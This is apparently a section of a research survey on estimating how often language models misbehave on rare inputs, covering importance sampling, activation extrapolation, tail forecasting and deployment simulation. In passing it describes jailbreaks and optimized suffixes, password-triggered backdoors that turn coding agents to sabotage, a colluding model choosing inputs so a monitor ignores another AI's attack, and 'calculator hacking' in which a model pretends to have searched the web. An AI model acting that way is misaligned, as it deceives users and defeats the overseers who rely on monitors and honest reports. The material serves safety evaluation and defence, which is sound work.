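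Casper and colleagues respond to the objection about unrealizable states by arguing that covering them makes LAT useful. Developers don't know which inputs will cause trouble after release, so training on a broader set of internal states may cover failures that a search over inputs would miss. A model would behave well on every input if it behaved well throughout a region containing every state a real input could produce. LAT doesn't guarantee this, because a norm ball doesn't contain all those states and a short gradient search can't check all the states it does contain.

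Christiano's two conditions for pseudo-inputs apply here too. A larger ball makes it easier for the adversary to find a failure but harder for the model to behave well everywhere. In tests by Assogba and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B became very safe but lost most of its ability to follow precise instructions, while Qwen-2.5-7B kept that ability but remained easier to jailbreak.

Defenders could measure how much of the search covers states that no text can produce. They could take the perturbed activations that cause the worst behavior and search for text that reproduces them, perhaps with the trained generator that De Schamphelaere and colleagues built to write text for a given direction. A close match would give them a real prompt to examine. If they found no match, the state might be impossible, or the prompt might be too hard to find, like one that contains the factors of RSA-2048.

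## Searching under a stated distribution of inputs

A prompt that makes a model misbehave matters more if somebody is likely to send it, and fluency is only a rough guide to that. A more direct approach is to write down a distribution D, which gives every possible input a probability, and ask how often the behavior occurs when inputs come from D. For a model that always gives the same output for the same input, the answer is

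p = Σ D(x), summed over every input x that triggers the behavior

Suppose p is one in ten million. A model that answers a billion queries will fail about 100 times, but a developer who tests a million queries beforehand has about a 90% chance of seeing no failures. Now suppose the only trigger is a string with probability 10⁻⁴⁰. The expected number of failures in a billion queries is 10⁻³¹, so the string will not turn up unless someone searches for it.

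p also depends on the number of such strings. If 10³³ strings trigger the behavior and each has a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰, p is again one in ten million. Finding one of these strings doesn't show how many others there are.

### Estimates that need an example

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied how to estimate p when it is too small to measure by plain sampling. They used three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight distributions that pick each token independently. One distribution draws random English words, and another draws capital letters and punctuation after "He screamed:" or "She screamed:". The behavior was the model predicting a chosen token t as the most likely next token.

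The paper ran each model on 2³² random inputs, about 4.3 billion, to find the true probabilities of output tokens. It then selected tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 inputs, too few for plain sampling to produce the chosen token even once in most cases.

Importance sampling draws inputs from another distribution q, under which the behavior is more common, and corrects for the change:

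p = average over x from q of [ D(x)/q(x) if x triggers the behavior, otherwise 0 ]

Suppose the triggering inputs have a total probability of 10⁻⁷ under D and 0.5 under q. About half the samples from q trigger the behavior, and each of those counts for 2 × 10⁻⁷ on average, so the overall average is 10⁻⁷.

Wu and Hilton tested two versions. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) adjusts the token probabilities at each position separately, using gradients to favor tokens that raise the logit of t. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) takes a random walk through whole inputs, with swaps proposed much as in GCG, and samples from

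q(x) ∝ D(x) · exp( (logit of t) / T )

The most probable input under q maximizes the logit plus T · log D(x). This is essentially the fluency-penalized objective, with D in place of the language model that measures fluency and T as the penalty weight. Unlike the weight in a penalized search, which changes which input scores highest, T affects how precise the estimate is. The correction by D(x)/q(x) keeps the quantity being estimated the same.

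Both versions have to find inputs that trigger the behavior, and return zero if they find none. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a cryptographic function that scrambles the input into 256 bits. Finding an input with a particular hash is computationally infeasible, but treating the output as random immediately gives a probability estimate of 2⁻²⁵⁶.

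### Estimates that don't

Activation extrapolation works more like the second approach to the hash. It fits a distribution to the model's activations or logits on ordinary samples from D, then estimates how much of that distribution would produce the behavior. Wu and Hilton's main method of this kind is Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD):

1. Run the model on n = 65,536 inputs from D. For each, record the final activation vector, a list of 512 numbers that one matrix multiplication turns into logits.
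2. Shift and rescale the vectors so that their mean is zero and they vary equally in every direction, with no correlation between directions.
3. Find the shortest vector in the rescaled space that gives t the highest logit. If the activations were Gaussian, this would be the likeliest activation that produces t.
4. Split each recorded vector into a, its component in the direction of that shortest vector, and b, everything else.
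5. Combine every a with every b, including pairs from different inputs. This gives n² synthetic activations, about 4.3 billion. The estimate is the share that give t the highest logit.

For any given b, the values of a that produce t form a single interval, so the program can sort the values of a once and count how many fall in the interval for each b, without checking every pair.

Suppose t requires an unusually large a and an unusual b, and each occurs independently in one input in 10,000. Then p is 10⁻⁸, and plain sampling would need about 100 million inputs to see one example. Among 65,536 inputs, about 6.6 have the right a and 6.6 have the right b. Pairing every a with every b gives 4.3 billion pairs, of which about 43 succeed, and that fraction is also 10⁻⁸. But if t depended only on a, recombining would not help, because the pairs contain only values of a that occurred in the sample.

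The method treats a and b as independent, but rescaling only removes their correlation. QLD's estimate will be too low if the right a and the right b tend to occur in the same inputs, and too high if they tend to exclude each other.

Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with the Itakura–Saito loss, r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. A perfect estimate scores 0, one ten times too high scores 1.4, and one ten times too low scores 6.7. The last column gives the typical factor by which the estimates were off, calculated from a second measure, the average squared error of the logarithms.

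| Method | Loss, one layer | Loss, two layers | Loss, four layers | Typical error, four layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same guess for every token | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 | 14-fold |
| Gaussian fitted to the gap between logits | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 | 12-fold |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 | 9-fold |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 | 7-fold |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 | 5-fold |

QLD performed better than guessing but worse than both kinds of importance sampling. With many more samples, it improved but then leveled off, still worse than both, which suggests that the independence assumption is the main problem.

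Wu and Hilton nevertheless see a use for methods like QLD in training. A developer could train a model to lower the estimated probability of a bad behavior. If the estimate comes from importance sampling, this amounts to adversarial training, because the estimate depends on the examples found. Training against a QLD estimate could reduce the probability of a failure that nobody has managed to trigger.

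### The July 2026 re-evaluation

An estimate of zero has an infinite Itakura–Saito loss. Wu and Hilton avoided this by passing each method's estimates through a formula fitted to the true probabilities. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) object that nobody would know those probabilities in practice. They repeated the benchmark without the formula, using a loss that stays finite at zero. They also fixed a bug in the QLD code, which improved QLD's results.

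The table shows the average losses when overestimates and underestimates count about equally.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHIS | 456 | 453 | 380 |
| ITGIS | 225 | 443 | 707 |
| QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 |
| GA-AMLS | 17 | 51 | 28 |

Importance sampling now does worse than QLD because it often found no triggering input for the rarest tokens and returned zero. Wu and Hilton's formula had turned those zeros into reasonable low estimates.

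Parulekar and Liu's own method, GA-AMLS (Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting), starts with 2,000 activation vectors and scores each by how close t comes to having the highest logit. It keeps the top 40%, copies them to restore the number to 2,000, and moves the copies at random without letting their scores fall below the cutoff. It repeats this until t has the highest logit. A one-in-a-billion event takes about 23 rounds, since 0.4²³ is about 10⁻⁹.

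The best method depends on whether overestimates or underestimates matter more. QLD tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Under a loss that penalizes underestimates heavily, it beat GA-AMLS on all three models, with an average loss of 7.9 against 670 on the smallest. GA-AMLS also takes 300 to 400 times as long per token as QLD. Its advantage in the table is less certain than it looks, because a one-in-a-billion token appears only about four times in 4.3 billion samples, so the measured probability used as ground truth is uncertain by about 48%. When Parulekar and Liu excluded the tokens with the fewest appearances, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD consistently.

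GA-AMLS also assumes a distribution of activations, by default a Student-t distribution, which gives extreme values more probability than a Gaussian does. In a test with random hexadecimal characters and 12 target tokens, 11 of the estimates were at least 1,000 times too low with a Gaussian, compared with only one with the default. The estimates therefore depend heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution's tails, where there are few samples. As in latent adversarial training, some of the extreme activations may also not correspond to any actual text.

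### RARETRAP's distribution over prompts

Those experiments concern single tokens in very small models. RARETRAP, which Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimates how often whole responses go wrong, and needs only the ability to send prompts and read the replies. It builds its distribution from the token embeddings of a second model, called the surrogate:

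1. Draw 200 random numbers from a standard Gaussian.
2. For each of 40 positions in the prompt, apply a different fixed rotation to the same 200 numbers and map the result into the surrogate's embedding space. The mapping uses the average and the spread of the real token embeddings.
3. At each position, pick the token with the nearest embedding, then convert the 40 tokens into text.

The probability of a prompt is the share of Gaussian draws that produce it. This distribution is explicit and reproducible, but it doesn't favor natural prompts because nothing in the procedure makes neighboring tokens fit together.

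RARETRAP uses subset simulation to reach rare behavior. It sends the target model 1,000 prompts and keeps the 100 with the most severe responses. It then makes small random changes to the numbers behind these prompts to generate 900 more whose responses are at least as severe as the cutoff for that 100. It keeps the 100 prompts with the most severe responses from the combined 1,000 and repeats the process.

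Eshra and colleagues applied this to responses of at least 20,000 tokens, which waste computing resources. For Qwen3-14B, with its own embeddings as the surrogate, the longest tenth of the first set of responses had at least 440 tokens, and the longest tenth of the second set had at least 645. In the third set, 331 of the 1,000 responses reached 20,000 tokens. The estimated probability of such a response is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.331, or 0.33%, based on 2,800 responses in total.

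The table shows their estimates for ten open models. A response counts as repetition when almost none of its short token sequences are distinct. The alternative surrogate is Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct in the last two rows and the target model in the others.

| Target model | Long response: Qwen3-0.6B surrogate | Long response: alternative surrogate | Repetition: Qwen3-0.6B surrogate | Repetition: alternative surrogate |
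|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.5% | 99.5% | 44.5% | 99.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.0% | 35.0% | 22.5% | 45.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 9.0% | 1.9% | 7.4% | 2.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.8% | 30.5% | 6.4% | 48.5% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 1.6% | 0.39% | 2.3% | 0.73% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 0.93% | 54.5% | 1.8% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.39% | 0.33% | 0.61% | 0.04% |
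| Qwen3.8-27B | 7.2% | 8.6% | 5.0% | 0.09% |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 0.13% | 0.67% | 5.7% | 0.61% |

Most of these behaviors are not very rare. In 16 of the 40 cases, the first 200 prompts were enough to estimate the probability directly. Eshra and colleagues compared four configurations with plain sampling and found close agreement, but they didn't test the method's accuracy on much rarer events.

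Changing the surrogate changed the estimate by a factor of up to 59, with the largest change for long responses from Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2. Both estimates can be correct because they measure the same model under different distributions. Eshra and colleagues therefore describe the figures as controlled comparisons, not estimates of how often users will see the behavior. When they sent the prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6, the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of them, which is another sign that the prompts bear little resemblance to ordinary traffic.

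### Forecasting from a smaller sample

Chatbots usually sample their responses at random, so the same query can elicit a behavior one time and not the next. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one response to it shows the behavior. Low probabilities can add up. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of eliciting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one such answer is about 63%.

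Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that −log Q(n) tends to follow a power law in n, as extreme value theory predicts under certain conditions. They fit the law to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in a small sample, then extrapolated it to larger n.

For example, suppose that −log Q(n) is 20 at 100 queries and 10 at 1,000. If it keeps halving with every tenfold increase in queries, it will be 5 at 10,000 and 2.5 at 100,000. The corresponding elicitation probabilities are about 2 in a billion, 0.005%, 0.7% and 8%. A developer who had tested only 1,000 queries would probably have seen no failures, but could predict that some of the next 100,000 would be dangerous.

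To test this, the team had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous substances, asking how to make it. They measured the probability that several Claude models would answer with one specific harmful sentence. Using 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

The power-law forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders on average. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of extrapolating from the highest, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the power law.

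The team also tested ordinary use with 100,000 system prompts that set a model up as an assistant in areas such as sales or medicine. The model then answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. When no prompt in the small sample made the bad answer the more likely one, forecasts of that answer's highest probability were off by 14 percentage points on average, compared with 18 for the simpler method.

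Measuring elicitation probabilities for free-form answers requires many responses per query. Newer methods try to reduce this number by keeping the prompt fixed and searching over outputs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies importance sampling, using a version of the model steered towards harmful answers as q. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model but allocates more of the sampling budget to partial responses whose internal activations suggest that the event will occur. As *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out, the risk in deployment may still depend on an average over inputs, so these methods do not remove the need for D.

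### Whether a bad input has to be likely

Irving, Bloom and Korbak ask for a string that makes a model misbehave, but they don't require the string to be likely. A reader objected that enough optimization can make a model say almost anything. The reader cited a measurement in which an attacker who controls the embedding at a single position can dictate about 124 tokens of output with a 50% success rate. Real tokens give an attacker less control, but often enough to make the model misbehave. If a safe model is one that no input can make misbehave, then probably no current model is safe. That definition also doesn't distinguish a model with hidden bad intentions from one forced to recite a sentence.

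In a related argument about testing, Jones and colleagues say that optimization can find failures too rare ever to occur in use and can miss failures by searching the wrong kind of input.

Irving, Bloom and Korbak have a narrower target. They assume that the model in some sense already contains knowledge of a context in which it would, for instance, insert a security hole into code. The difficulty is defining such contexts without including every jailbreak.

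The objector suggested a definition based on outputs. It would exclude a single bad token or sentence but include a long series of bad outputs, each leading to the next, as when a model carries out a plan to seize power. The objector conceded that this might still include jailbreaks. A commenter agreed, because a strong jailbreak could push a model with no bad intentions into such a series. The commenter proposed adding a condition on inputs, that the model be unlikely to produce such a series when nobody is trying to cause it. Another commenter suggested restricting the search to plausible inputs, for example by limiting their perplexity.

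Applied to four hypothetical cases, the two kinds of definition give these results.

| Case | Likely under ordinary inputs | Sustained bad behavior |
|---|---|---|
| An optimized suffix makes a model recite one harmful sentence | No | No |
| An ordinary question gets one dangerously wrong answer | Yes | No |
| A jailbreak turns a coding agent to sabotage for hours | No | Yes |
| A secret password turns a coding agent to sabotage for hours | No | Yes |

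The last two cases get the same answers, although only the password reveals a behavior that somebody trained into the model. Requiring both conditions would exclude the password along with the jailbreak. It would also exclude finding inputs that make an AI monitor ignore another AI's attack, which is one of the uses Irving, Bloom and Korbak propose. A colluding model would choose such an input deliberately, so ordinary traffic is the wrong distribution for that problem.

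Wu and Hilton suggest a distribution wide enough to give some probability to anything the model could receive in use, which would include both the password and the jailbreaks. If D picks 20 tokens uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000, every string has the same probability, about 10⁻⁹⁴, whether it is a password, a jailbreak or nonsense. Telling these inputs apart then depends almost entirely on how the output is defined. Wu and Hilton therefore want a definition of catastrophe so demanding that a model could not meet it by accident.

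### Who writes the prompts

Past traffic is the most natural choice of D for estimating what ordinary users will encounter. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply and had an unreleased OpenAI model write a new one. They counted how often 20 kinds of misbehavior occurred in the new replies and compared the rates with those after release.

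The predictions were generally within a factor of two to five. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same, partly because many rates hardly changed.

The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Most of this error came from differences between the test environment and the real one. If the environment had matched perfectly, using older conversations would have put the predictions off by a factor of at most about 2.5 in any category. Past traffic therefore represented future traffic well between these releases, although Williams and colleagues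 warn that it may not when a model gains new abilities or tools.

The sample also excludes business accounts, API users, conversations with file attachments and people who don't allow OpenAI to use their data. Outside researchers have even less data. When the team used WildChat, a public dataset of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold.

For failures too rare to appear in such a sample, Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for the oversampling, which is again importance sampling.

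None of these methods accounts for users who adapt. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. They also simulate attackers who don't learn from the model's replies, whereas real attackers revise failed prompts and share the ones that work.

If such a change makes no input more than K times as likely as it was under D, the failure rate can rise at most K-fold. A failure with a probability of 10⁻¹² would stay at or below one in a billion for any K up to 1,000, a range that may well cover a new season or a new group of customers. But suppose someone publishes a jailbreak whose probability under D was 10⁻⁴⁰, and 1,000 people paste it into the next billion queries. Its probability is now one in a million, so K is at least 10³⁴ and the bound is useless. To prepare for that, a defender has to search for strings that are extremely unlikely under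 D.
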